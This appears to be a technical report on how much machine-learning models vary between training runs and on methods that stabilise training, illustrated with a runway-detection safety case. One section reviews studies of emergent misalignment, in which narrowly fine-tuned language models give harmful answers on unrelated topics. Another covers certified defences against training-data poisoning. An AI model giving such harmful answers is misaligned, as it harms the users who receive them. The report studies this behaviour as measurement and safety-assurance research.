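D'Amour and colleagues found a similar problem in a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random weights at the start of the final training stage, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The models' performance varied more on these photographs than on the standard test set. Some extra variation was expected because the new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set. After allowing for this, the researchers calculated that a difference as large as the one they saw would occur by chance only 0.7% of the time.

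They also checked how well the predicted risks matched the actual frequency of disease. Two of the models performed almost identically on the four familiar camera types but differed clearly on the fifth. A runway detector that had passed every test on images from one camera could have the same problem if the aircraft manufacturer changed its camera supplier.

D'Amour and colleagues' evidence from photographs of skin conditions is weaker. Across ten retrained models, accuracy varied more for some skin types than overall. Chance could easily explain this for three of the four types they tested. For the fourth, the probability of such a result by chance was 3%, but across four tests the probability of at least one result that extreme is about 11%. They describe these results as exploratory.

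### Whether the variation is harmless

Jordan concludes that all seeds perform almost equally well on new images of the same kind as the training data. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a seed can make a large difference, but this conflicts little with Jordan's claim because they also tested other kinds of images. On ordinary ImageNet images, they found that the variation between seeds was about what randomly distributed errors would produce.

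Jordan, for his part, tested his 1,000 ImageNet networks on unfamiliar kinds of image. After removing the noise from the limited test sets, he estimated these real differences between runs:

| Test images | Standard deviation of true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 0.034 |
| A second set that imitates the first | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many sketches | 0.181 |
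| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

At the last figure, a group of 50 runs would typically include two networks whose accuracy on sketches differs by more than a percentage point. Each side has therefore confirmed the other's main result.

Their practical advice still differs. Jordan suggests that if every run has the same underlying quality, a developer can train each configuration once. D'Amour and colleagues warn that a stress test of one model is evidence about that model, and that conclusions about the learning algorithm need tests across several seeds. The advice from D'Amour and colleagues is better for a runway detector, because fog, snow and new cameras will produce images unlike those it learned from. Jordan names such shifts as an exception to his conclusion.

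Even on ordinary images, the variation is harmless only if the average error rate is all that matters. A retrained detector with the same error rate can still make errors that the safety case does not cover, and a crew that has learned where the old detector fails would have to learn where the new one does.

Training several models and keeping the best gains almost nothing on ordinary images, but the models do differ in accuracy under stress, so selection can help there. The best of 50 networks like those of D'Amour and colleagues would typically be about five points more accurate than the average one on pixelated images.

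However, a network that does well under one kind of stress may be no better than average under another. Jordan found almost no correlation between networks' accuracy on most pairs of his image collections. The clearest exception was a pair of collections that both contained many sketches. The runway company therefore can't choose the detector that does best in fog and expect it to cope well with snow or a new camera. The company would have to test every retrained detector in each condition that matters and check the chosen one on fresh images, because the best result out of 50 is partly luck.

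## Large pretrained models and their fine-tuning

Experiments with small image networks assume that the developer can start training again from nothing. A company that builds on a large pretrained model usually can't. Somebody trained the base model once, with far more data and hardware than the company has, and the company only refines it. The learning algorithm then has two stages:

θ₀ = pretrain(S₀, r₀, h₀, p₀)

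f = fine-tune(θ₀, S, r, h, p)

The company can vary everything in the second line except θ₀, the pretrained weights. It has only one set, so it can't observe how a different pretraining run would have changed its product. EASA apparently doesn't require applicants to find out, but an assessor may still want to know. Most of the evidence comes from language models, which learn to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

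### Two seeds and one small layer

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 2,100 times on four sentence-classification tasks. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only a new final layer, with 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters, was initialised randomly. To separate the effect of this initialisation from that of the order of the training data, they combined each of 25 initialisations with each of 25 data orders (15 of each on the largest task).

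In one task with only 2,500 training examples, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points when only the data order changed, 6.7 when only the initial weights changed, and 6.9 when both did. The first two variances add up to almost twice the variance when both changed, so more than four-fifths of that total variance comes from the particular combination of weights and order rather than from either one alone. On the largest task, with 67,000 examples, the standard deviation when both changed was only 0.28 points.

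Dodge and colleagues concluded that some seeds are better than others because the best and worst seeds differed significantly in all eight comparisons. But they chose the best and worst after seeing the results, from 300 possible pairs among 25 seeds. Correcting for this choice leaves only two comparisons significant. Stronger evidence is that one initialisation seed ranked in the top three on all four tasks. If the rankings were random, the chance of at least one seed doing so would be about 0.5%.

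### Runs that never learn the task

Much of the spread on the smaller tasks came from runs in which BERT learned nothing. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, count a run as failed if the final model is no more accurate than one that always outputs the most common label. Other researchers had blamed these failures on small data sets or on the loss of what the model had learned in pretraining.

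To test the first explanation, they fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 examples from each of three larger tasks, with 25 seeds per task. When they trained for three passes over this data, which takes few steps, many more runs failed than with the full data. When they trained on the same examples for as many steps as with the full data, only one of the 75 runs failed, so the failures were due to the small number of steps rather than the small number of examples.

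The failed models had lost some of their ability to predict text and had not learned the new task. Their training loss stayed near 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the loss from guessing between two labels. Mosbach and colleagues found that the gradients in the lower layers had almost vanished early in training, so those layers barely changed.

One contributing cause was a missing correction in Adam, the optimiser. The correction multiplies the learning rate at step t by

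√(1 − 0.999ᵗ) / (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

which is about 0.15 at step 10 and 0.8 at step 1,000. BERT's original fine-tuning recipe omitted this factor, so its early steps were several times larger than Adam's designers intended. Restoring it made fine-tuning more stable, as did training for longer at a lower learning rate. Some variation remained, because runs with the same training loss still differed on held-out data.

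Variation between fine-tuning runs also depended on the size of the model. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the same task. After removing the noise caused by the limited test set, he estimated that true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. Testing the fine-tuning procedure only on the smaller model would therefore have underestimated the larger model's spread about tenfold.

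### One hundred copies and a test of syntax

Even when no run fails, fine-tuned copies can differ in ways that don't show up on the standard test. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. Only the final layer's initial weights and the data order varied between runs, as in the experiments by Dodge and colleagues.

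On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies gave the same answer on 93.1% of examples on average. They disagreed on the other 6.9%, which is less than half the error rate of about 16%, so the copies shared many of their errors. All 100 got the same 526 of the 9,815 examples wrong.

The researchers then tested the models on examples where a shortcut fails. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the two sentences contain the same words will answer that it does. Accuracy on examples of this type ranged from 0% to 66% across the fine-tuned models. Someone who had fine-tuned BERT only once could have concluded that it handles word order moderately well or that it ignores word order completely.

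According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that used syntax and those that used the shortcut lay in separate low-loss regions, even though all the copies had the same starting point. If the runway company fine-tunes a pretrained image network, it should therefore compare the fine-tuned copies both on its standard test images and on images where a likely shortcut fails, such as roads with white stripes.

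### Pretraining the same model ten times

A few research groups have repeated the pretraining itself, mostly with models that are small by current standards. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and released nine new runs for each size in addition to the existing one. They varied the seed, which changed both the initial weights and the composition of the batches. They describe language modelling as largely stable because average accuracy and the course of learning were similar across most seeds.

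Individual answers were less consistent. Agreement on multiple-choice questions, measured with Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), ended at about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, where chance agreement is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Models this small still make many mistakes, so frequent disagreement is unsurprising.

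Agreement was higher, about 0.7, after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when the models had barely begun to give sensible answers. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models all started with the same wrong default.

In two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, the training loss spiked and the final accuracy was well below that of the other eight. Two failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate of between about 3% and 56%, so this experiment gives only a rough idea of the risk a developer takes by pretraining once.

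Other studies that repeated training were smaller still. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times for each source of randomness. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both seeds varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Five runs each are too few to distinguish these figures, but they fit the pattern in image networks, where any single source produces nearly the full variation. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) retrained a 42-million-parameter Spanish-language cybersecurity model from scratch with three further seeds. On one benchmark the original scored 0.70 and each of the others 0.80, so the first run alone would have given too low a figure.

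### Repeating the test or repeating the training

In published results for language models, "seed" often refers to the random seed used to generate answers rather than the one used in training. A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so the same trained model can score differently each time it is tested. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on models that solve mathematics problems in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*.

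The 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model averaged 28.7% on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across ten seeds for sampling answers. Each problem is worth 3.3 points. Running a related model on a different computing cluster changed its score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. Changing the evaluation software lowered another model's score from 22.2% to 17.7%.

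These effects are large enough to account for many published improvements. Several groups had trained R1-Distill further with reinforcement learning and reported gains, in one case of 10 to 15 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the resulting models under uniform conditions, most were not significantly better than R1-Distill. The exception was DeepScaleR, which averaged 37.0% on the same 30 problems and also improved on other tests. Models trained on written-out solutions improved more consistently.

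Averaging ten tests reduces the uncertainty about R1-Distill's score to about 1.5 points, but it doesn't show what a second training run would produce. Because DeepScaleR is one trained model, its result is evidence that this model is better than R1-Distill, but not that its training procedure would succeed again. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the spread between fine-tuning runs was roughly twice the test-sampling error that researchers usually report.

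An applicant who relies on a supplier's documentation, such as the system card that an AI company publishes with a model, should therefore check whether the error bars come from repeating the tests on one model, repeating the fine-tuning or repeating the pretraining.

### How much reinforcement learning varies

In reinforcement learning, a language model generates several answers to each question, a program scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. The random seed influences which answers the model generates, and therefore the data it is trained on.

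Published spreads range from negligible to very large. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) covers models that write code, and *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) covers an agent that does software tasks. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) describes a method that trains an input image instead of the model's weights, and *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) repeats the training of an agent that acts by clicking.

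| Work | Parameters | Repetitions | Spread in the test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion | 3 seeds | standard deviation of 0.5 points or less |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion | 3 seeds | standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.0 points |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | 8 billion | 3 runs, one with a different learning rate | about 2 points |
| *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* | 0.8 billion | 3 seeds | 68.4% to 83.2% on the most variable task |
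| *Teach it to stop, not just to click* | not comparable | 5 seeds | 0.00 to 0.86 |

The last result corrected an earlier draft, which had relied on a single run that scored 0 out of 14. If every run faced 14 tasks, chance on individual tasks would produce a standard deviation of at most 13 points. The measured standard deviation was about 30 points, so chance on individual tasks doesn't fully explain the differences between runs. The scores fell into two clusters, much like BERT's failed and successful runs.

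With a spread that large, a single comparison between two training methods is nearly worthless. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* calculates that a true improvement of 7.7 points would appear as a deterioration 33% to 44% of the time. The number of seeds that each method needs for a reliable comparison is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the true improvement. The constants give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 5 points for its own reinforcement learning, so detecting an improvement of 5 points takes 16 seeds per method, and an improvement of 2 points takes 99. At 30 points, detecting a 2-point improvement would take about 3,500.

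The larger models in the table varied less, but they also learned different tasks with different methods. Only *Correctness vs Efficiency* compares two sizes on the same task, with three seeds each. Jordan found that the larger BERT model varied more, so an applicant can't assume that a larger model is more stable.

### Two programs that calculate different probabilities

Reinforcement learning can also collapse, with accuracy rising for a while and then falling. One cause is that developers generally use one program to generate answers quickly and another to calculate the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they round and add numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The second program therefore calculates the gradients as if the answers came from a slightly different model than the one that generated them.

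Small differences can accumulate over a long answer. If the training program gave every token a probability 0.1% higher than the generating program did, their probabilities for a 5,000-token answer would differ by a factor of 1.001⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 148. In reality the errors partly cancel.

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch to the number format. The older FP16 format uses more of its bits for precision and fewer for range than BF16, the usual 16-bit format. The next number after 1 is 1.00098 in FP16 and 1.0078 in BF16. Changing to FP16 reduced the mismatch over whole answers by a factor of about 24.

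They then trained a model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a sound method should reach nearly 100% accuracy. With BF16, a standard method collapsed after peaking at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another. With FP16, training stayed stable and reached about 99%. The mismatch grew before each collapse, so a developer could monitor it as a warning sign.

The differences between the two programs depend on more than the number format. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared an ordinary model with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. In the ordinary model, the differences were small and consistent with BF16 rounding. In the mixture-of-experts models, a few differences were very large, mostly because the two programs sometimes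 selected different subnetworks. A near tie between subnetworks is enough to cause this, as it was for the decision tree's first split. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) adds that two programs can disagree even when both use BF16, because one rounds an intermediate result that the other keeps at higher precision.

For a stability analysis, the generating program is therefore part of the learning algorithm, and an update to it could make an otherwise successful run collapse. Qi and colleagues varied the number format, the method and the software but not the seed, so their results don't give the probability of a collapse under fixed settings.

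### Whether misbehaviour recurs from seed to seed

McCoy and colleagues' result raises the question of whether safety-relevant behaviour also depends on the seed. Emergent misalignment is a much-studied safety problem in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports how often three fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers, based on 1,344 answers from each. The rate was 26.8% after fine-tuning on medical data, 34.5% on financial data and 27.3% on sports data. The paper gives one rate per data set, not one per seed, so these figures don't show how much the rate would change if a model were retrained on the same data. If it varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two runs would have a standard deviation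 of 7.1 points, and the 7.7-point gap between the medical and financial models would be unremarkable.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and data set, but uses only one fine-tuning seed for each. According to the paper, its uncertainty estimates leave out most of the variation between fine-tuning runs.

Evidence on other changes to training is mixed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one narrow data set, looking for a solution that fitted the data equally well without the broad misbehaviour. They found no strong example, which suggests that the misbehaviour did not depend on one particular schedule. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Both could be right, since one varied the schedule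 and the other the data. Neither result shows how often the misbehaviour appears across random seeds.

Developers should report the rate of harmful answers for every seed, because an average can hide large differences between seeds. Suppose a developer fine-tunes 30 models with different seeds, of which 27 give harmful answers 1% of the time and three do so 60% of the time. The average is 6.9%, which does not match any of the models. A developer who trained only one model would see a rate of 1% nine times out of ten, and asking that model more questions would only make the 1% more precise. Developers should also report how often the model from each seed refuses dangerous requests.

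### Substitutes for a second pretraining run

A developer who can't repeat the pretraining has four cheaper options, each of which leaves part of the algorithm untested.

| Substitute | What the developer repeats | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | the last stage, from one base model | any effect of the pretraining data and seed |
| Branching from a late checkpoint | the end of pretraining | everything before the branch |
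| Small-scale proxies | the whole process, with a smaller model | problems that appear only at full size |
| Hyperparameter transfer | the search for good settings, on a smaller model | the spread between runs at full size |

An applicant can often repeat only the fine-tuning, but this is enough to reveal failed runs and differences like those among McCoy and colleagues' copies. The applicant's claim then has to be limited to the fine-tuning. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) is a good example. It repeated its last training stage with three seeds, obtained accuracies of 69.2%, 67.7% and 67.2%, and stated that these figures depend on the shared starting point and don't measure the variation of the full training process.

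Branching means saving a copy partway through pretraining and continuing from it several times with different data orders. In image networks, changes made late in training caused less disagreement than early ones, so the branches will probably agree more than independent runs would. They also share everything that happened before the copy was saved. In the two failed runs that van der Wal and colleagues observed, the weight statistics looked unusual long before the test scores fell. Branches from a healthy checkpoint could easily all stay healthy, and the developer would not learn that another seed fails.

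In 2023 Wortsman and colleagues showed that some instabilities known from large language models also appear in small ones at high learning rates, so developers can study them with less compute. Problems not yet seen in large models are harder to look for in small ones. Van der Wal and colleagues found no failed runs among the 40 models of up to 160 million parameters, but two among the ten largest. If size made no difference, there would be only a 3.7% chance of both failures being among the ten largest.

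The same researchers tried to use small models to identify the failures in the large one. They used weight statistics to sort the small models' checkpoints into five phases, then applied the same phases to the ten largest models. The time each run spent in each phase accounted for over 90% of the variation in final accuracy, except when the phases came from the smallest model. This result is limited evidence for the method, because they fitted the relationship to the same ten runs, two of which were extreme. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, by which time a developer has paid for most of the run.

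Hyperparameter transfer adjusts the initial weights and learning rates to the width of the network, so that the best learning rate is similar for small and large models. This spares the developer an expensive search, but it doesn't measure how much the large model's results vary between runs. If Jordan is right that the best learning rate is generally the largest one that doesn't cause real differences between runs, a small error in the transfer could make the large model's learning rate high enough to cause them.

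Several organisations publish pretrained image networks, so the company could also fine-tune five of them, four times each, to make runway detectors. It could then compare how often detectors disagree when they share a base model with how often they disagree when they don't. The base models would differ in their data and design as well as their seeds, so this comparison would probably overstate the effect of a new pretraining seed. If the detectors still disagreed on fewer than 2% of the test images, the choice of base model would matter little on images of that kind. If they disagreed on many more, the company would have to limit its claim to the base model it uses, and repeat the analysis whenever the supplier replaces that model.

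## Making training more stable

Suppose runway detectors trained on different flights disagree on 4% of the test images, when the acceptance level is 3%. The company should first look for a cause it can remove directly. If the extra disagreement comes from foggy flights that only some training sets include, collecting more foggy flights will probably help more than any change to the algorithm. If a few training runs failed outright, a lower learning rate may be enough. Otherwise the company has to change the learning algorithm and repeat the stability analysis. Some changes come with a mathematical guarantee, but they lower accuracy or increase the data or computing power needed, often by a large amount.

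### Averaging over random halves of the data

Bagging, which Breiman proposed in 1996, trains many models on random selections ("bags") of the training data and averages their scores. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved that this stabilises any algorithm whose scores lie between 0 and 1. Let p be the share of the n training images in each bag. For any training set and any one test image, at most a share δ of the training images can each move the averaged score by more than ε when somebody removes them, provided that

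δε² ≥ p / (4(n − 1)(1 − p))

With 20,000 training images, bags half that size and ε = 0.05, δ is 1/(4 × 19,999 × 0.0025), or about 0.5%. So at most 100 of the images could each move the score by more than 0.05.

The reason is fairly simple. Removing an image has the same effect as ignoring every bag that contains it, so the score shifts a lot only if bags with the image give very different scores from bags without it. But scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, and that variance has to cover the effects of all 20,000 images. If each image enters a bag independently with probability p, then

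Σ shiftᵢ² ≤ p / (4(1 − p))

For p = 1/2 the right-hand side is 0.25, which allows 100 shifts of 0.05, 25 shifts of 0.1, or one shift of 0.5.

| Share of images in each bag | Images that could move a score by more than 0.05 | Largest shift from one image |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 900 | 0.9 |

Smaller bags are more stable, but each network then learns from less data. The last column shows a real weakness. Soloff and colleagues proved that no better worst-case guarantee is possible without assumptions about the algorithm, because a model might memorise its training images. For the runway detector, an influential image could be the only photograph of a runway crossed by a road. The 100 influential images can also differ for each test image.

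The theorem needs no assumptions about the data, and Kim and Barber's limit on testing does not apply because the guarantee comes from how the company builds the model. However, the theorem assumes infinitely many bags, and with finitely many, the choice of bags adds noise. Even for a guarantee half as strong on both counts, that at most 1% of the training images can move a score by more than 0.1, the company would need about 5,300 networks, and the aircraft would have to run all of them on every image. With ten networks, the formula allows a shift of more than 1, which guarantees nothing. Soloff and colleagues themselves call the required number of bags typically unrealistic.

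Bagging 5,300 models is more realistic for linear classifiers on frozen features. They train quickly, and the average of their linear scores is itself a linear score, so the aircraft needs only one classifier. These scores can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but a version of the theorem covers unbounded scores by measuring each shift relative to how much the scores vary between bags.

In simulations with 10,000 bags, each half the size of the training set, bagging made a very deep regression tree highly stable. It did the same for a logistic regression with almost no penalty, trained on 500 points with 200 features. With 1,000 points, the logistic regression was already stable, and bagging made little difference. A small neural network's instability slightly exceeded the theoretical limit without bagging, and bagging reduced it.

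The analysis so far concerns the removal of one image. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) extends the result to several images at once, but bagging is poorly suited to handling 200 labelling mistakes. A half-size bag contains about 100 of them, so almost every network is affected.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

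*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k bags that don't overlap, trains a network on each and combines their predictions by vote. Each wrong label can therefore affect only one network.

Suppose the winning output has A votes and the runner-up has B. Adding or removing one training image changes one part, and so at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After c such changes the count is A − c against B + c, so the output stays the same as long as

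c < (A − B) / 2

If 80 of 101 runway detectors vote "runway" and 21 vote "no runway", the lead is 59, and adding or removing up to 29 training images cannot change the output. Replacing an image counts as two changes, since the old and new images may belong to different parts of the training set. Changing a label also counts as two, unless the method assigns images to parts without using their labels, as Levine and Feizi do in a second version.

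The second version also lets the networks share features learned from all the images without their labels. Each network then learns only a final classifier from its own share of the labels. This makes a large difference to accuracy:

| Data | What the networks share | Networks | Accuracy | Changes that half of the test images tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | nothing | 50 | 70.2% | 9 images added or removed |
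| CIFAR-10 | nothing | 250 | 55.7% | 5 images added or removed |
| CIFAR-10 | features | 50 | 90.9% | 25 wrong labels |
| CIFAR-10 | features | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 wrong labels |
| Road signs | nothing | 50 | 89.2% | 20 images added or removed |
| Road signs | features | 50 | 97.1% | 25 wrong labels |
| Road signs | features | 400 | 95.8% | 176 wrong labels |

"Tolerate" here means that the output is correct and stays correct. To tolerate 200 wrong labels, the runway company would need at least 401 networks, even if they all agreed. Each would learn from about 50 labelled images, which might be enough with good shared features because there are only two classes. On the two-class task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, a specialised version was 95.5% accurate, and every correct output would have stayed correct with 5,952 wrong labels out of 13,007. But an error rate of 4.5% is still too high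 for a detector with a 3% limit.

The vote can become useless when there are too few labels to divide among the parts. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), plain partitioning into 100 parts reduced accuracy on one sparsely labelled data set to just over 20%. A modified method restored it to between 70% and 80%.

The guarantee also requires each network to depend only on its own part of the data. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the images before training, fix a seed for each part and make the training deterministic. If rounding differed between runs, a network's vote could change even though its part of the data hadn't. For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't cover a new seed.

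*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues, based on an unproved conjecture, that partition voting with the most data-efficient learner possible tolerates as many changes as any method could, up to a constant factor. The constant could matter in practice, because the simple count assumes that one wrong label is always enough to change a network's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many wrong labels each network can withstand. When the networks were robust, a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than very many small ones. So far the exact calculation covers only very wide networks.

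### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee meant to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its training data. It does so by limiting the effect of any one record, which makes it a form of stability too. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) gives the standard definition. For any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results,

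P(result from D) ≤ e^ε · P(result from D′) + δ

The probabilities are over the algorithm's random choices. The guarantee is called pure if δ = 0.

Take a loss between 0 and 1, and let a and b be its expected values on some test image after training on D and on D′. Under a pure guarantee, the probability that the loss exceeds any given level can grow by a factor of at most e^ε. The expected loss is the average of these probabilities over all levels from 0 to 1, so it obeys the same limit:

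a ≤ e^ε · b, and therefore a − b ≤ a(1 − e^(−ε)) ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)

This is a bound on uniform stability, with the loss averaged over seeds. For ε = 0.1, the expected loss can change by at most 0.095, which is a useful bound. For ε = 1, the bound is 0.63, which is too loose to be very informative. The factor e^ε is more informative when the loss is already small. If the detector's expected error rate is 2.5%, replacing one training image could raise it to at most 2.8% with ε = 0.1, which still meets the 3% limit. With ε = 1, it could reach 6.8%.

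An assessor should check what "differ in one record" means in the guarantee. If it means adding or removing a record, replacing one counts as two changes. ε also adds up across changed records, so 200 wrong labels turn ε = 0.1 into ε = 20, and e^20 is about 485 million. Keeping the total at 0.1 would require ε = 0.0005 for each label.

Published results are nowhere near that. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps each example's gradient and adds random noise at every training step. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports these accuracies for an 18-layer network on photographs of house numbers, with δ = 0.00001:

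| Method | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | 84.3% | 86.8% | 94.6% |
| The paper's new method | 92.4% | not reported | 94.6% |

DP-SGD lost ten percentage points of accuracy at ε = 3, where the bound on the change in expected loss is about 0.95. That guarantee may be worthwhile for privacy, but it is almost no evidence of stability. The new method loses only two points for the same guarantee. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, set up a public leaderboard where a company could look for a better method. Some loss of accuracy is probably unavoidable if the data have a long tail of rare scenes, since a private algorithm can't memorise the single example of each.

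Differential privacy also does not make training runs resemble one another. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) scored how private language models were in practice when trained under the same formal guarantee. For the larger model at ε = 4, the score's standard deviation was 0.28 between seeds and 0.56 between hyperparameter settings.

### Replicable algorithms

Bagging, voting and privacy limit the effect of a few changed examples. A replicable algorithm returns the same model even when all the data are new. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, call an algorithm ρ-reproducible (the word is now "replicable") if

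P( A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r) ) ≥ 1 − ρ

where S₁ and S₂ are independent samples from the same source and both runs use the same seed r. For the runway company, this would mean that a second data-collection campaign almost always led to an identical detector.

The basic technique is rounding. Suppose the company wants to estimate what share of images show a runway, to within 0.05. Two samples of 20,000 images might give 0.503 and 0.499. If the company divides the scale into intervals 0.1 wide and reports the midpoint of the interval containing the estimate, both samples usually give the same answer, differing only if a boundary falls between the two estimates. The seed sets the position of the boundaries at random, so that no true value is always close to one. If half of the images show a runway, the two estimates differ by 0.004 on average, and the answers differ about 4% of the time.

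Reducing this to 1% requires the estimates to be four times closer together, which takes sixteen times as many images. In general, the amount of data needed grows as 1/ρ², and Impagliazzo and colleagues proved that no method can do much better for estimates of this kind.

Learning a whole classifier replicably can take more examples than ordinary learning. *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues, 2026) considers learning one of |H| possible classifiers when one of them is perfect. Ordinary learning needs a number of examples proportional to log |H|, but the paper constructs problems for which replicable learning needs about (log |H|)^(3/2). It was already known that replicable learning can need about (log |H|)² examples when no classifier is perfect. The paper's proof applies only to extremely large families of classifiers, with a VC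 dimension of at least 10¹¹, so it doesn't give a usable number for the runway detector.

Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye (2025) point out in *Approximate Replicability in Learning* that exact replicability is sometimes impossible with any amount of data, even when learning a single cut-off on a continuous scale. They therefore study weaker versions. In one of them, two models may disagree, but the probability that their disagreement rate exceeds γ must be at most ρ. This is very close to what an acceptance level for new training flights requires. Any ordinary learner can achieve it with ρ = γ if it is run about 1/ρ² times on fresh data, ignoring constants and logarithms. For ρ = γ = 3%, that is about 1,100 training sets, or 22 million runway images. The company would do better to measure the disagreement of its existing algorithm, which may already be low enough.

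### Adjusting the training itself

Less demanding measures come without a guarantee, so the company has to test how well they work. A stronger penalty on the weights (regularisation) reduces how far one training image can move a linear classifier's score. But if the penalty shrinks the scores themselves in the same proportion, just as many outputs change, so the company should count changed outputs. For deep networks, Summers and Dinneen found that many of the approaches they tried made no apparent difference to the spread between training runs.

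Warm-up means starting with a very low learning rate and raising it gradually. In experiments by Kwok and colleagues, longer warm-up, wider networks and shallower networks each made training less sensitive to small changes in the weights. Combining these measures helped further but never removed the sensitivity near the start of training. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, networks still disagreed on over 10% of images after training that began with three passes of warm-up.

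Starting from a pretrained network had a much larger effect. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, although this varied between tasks. They also found that further pretraining made some language models less stable.

The end of the learning-rate schedule also matters. *Straight to Zero* (2025) trained a 111-million-parameter language model with five seeds for each setting. The final loss varied very little across seeds, except when the highest learning rate stayed constant throughout. In those runs the loss sometimes spiked, and some models didn't recover. Lowering the rate during training is therefore an easy first remedy for runs like these.

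Another option is to average the weights of several networks into one, which adds nothing to the aircraft's workload. This works only if the networks lie in the same low-loss region. For example, swapping the units of the two-unit network from the comparison of weights, 2 · max(0, x) + 5 · max(0, −3x), doesn't change its function, but averaging the weights of the original and swapped versions gives 7 · max(0, −x). At x = 1, both versions output 2, but the average outputs 0. Averaging is safer for late checkpoints of a single run, or for fine-tuned copies of one base model that have stayed close together. Researchers mostly use it to improve speed or accuracy, so its effect on the spread would need measuring.

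### Ensembles and distillation

Averaging the outputs of several networks avoids the problem with weights. Suppose 70% of training runs classify a certain image as a runway. Two detectors from separate runs disagree on it 42% of the time. If each detector is replaced by a majority vote of five independently trained detectors, two such votes disagree 27% of the time, and with 25 detectors about 3%. Voting doesn't help with an image on which runs split evenly, because two votes still disagree half the time however many detectors take part.

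Averaging pairs of Summers and Dinneen's image networks also raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. They then tested accelerated ensembling, which produces several networks with roughly the computation needed to train one. This reduced the variability between runs by 48%, and also averaging over altered copies of each test image brought the reduction to as much as 61%. According to *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023), much of the reduction in changed outputs from ensembles comes from higher accuracy, and some of the rest from lower variance.

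A company that fine-tunes a single base model can still build an ensemble by varying the data order. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, varying only the initial weights or only the data order gave most of the benefit, and the data order helped slightly more. The main difficulty is running and testing the ensemble. Five networks need about five times the computing power on board, and testing 93 ensembles of five takes 465 training runs.

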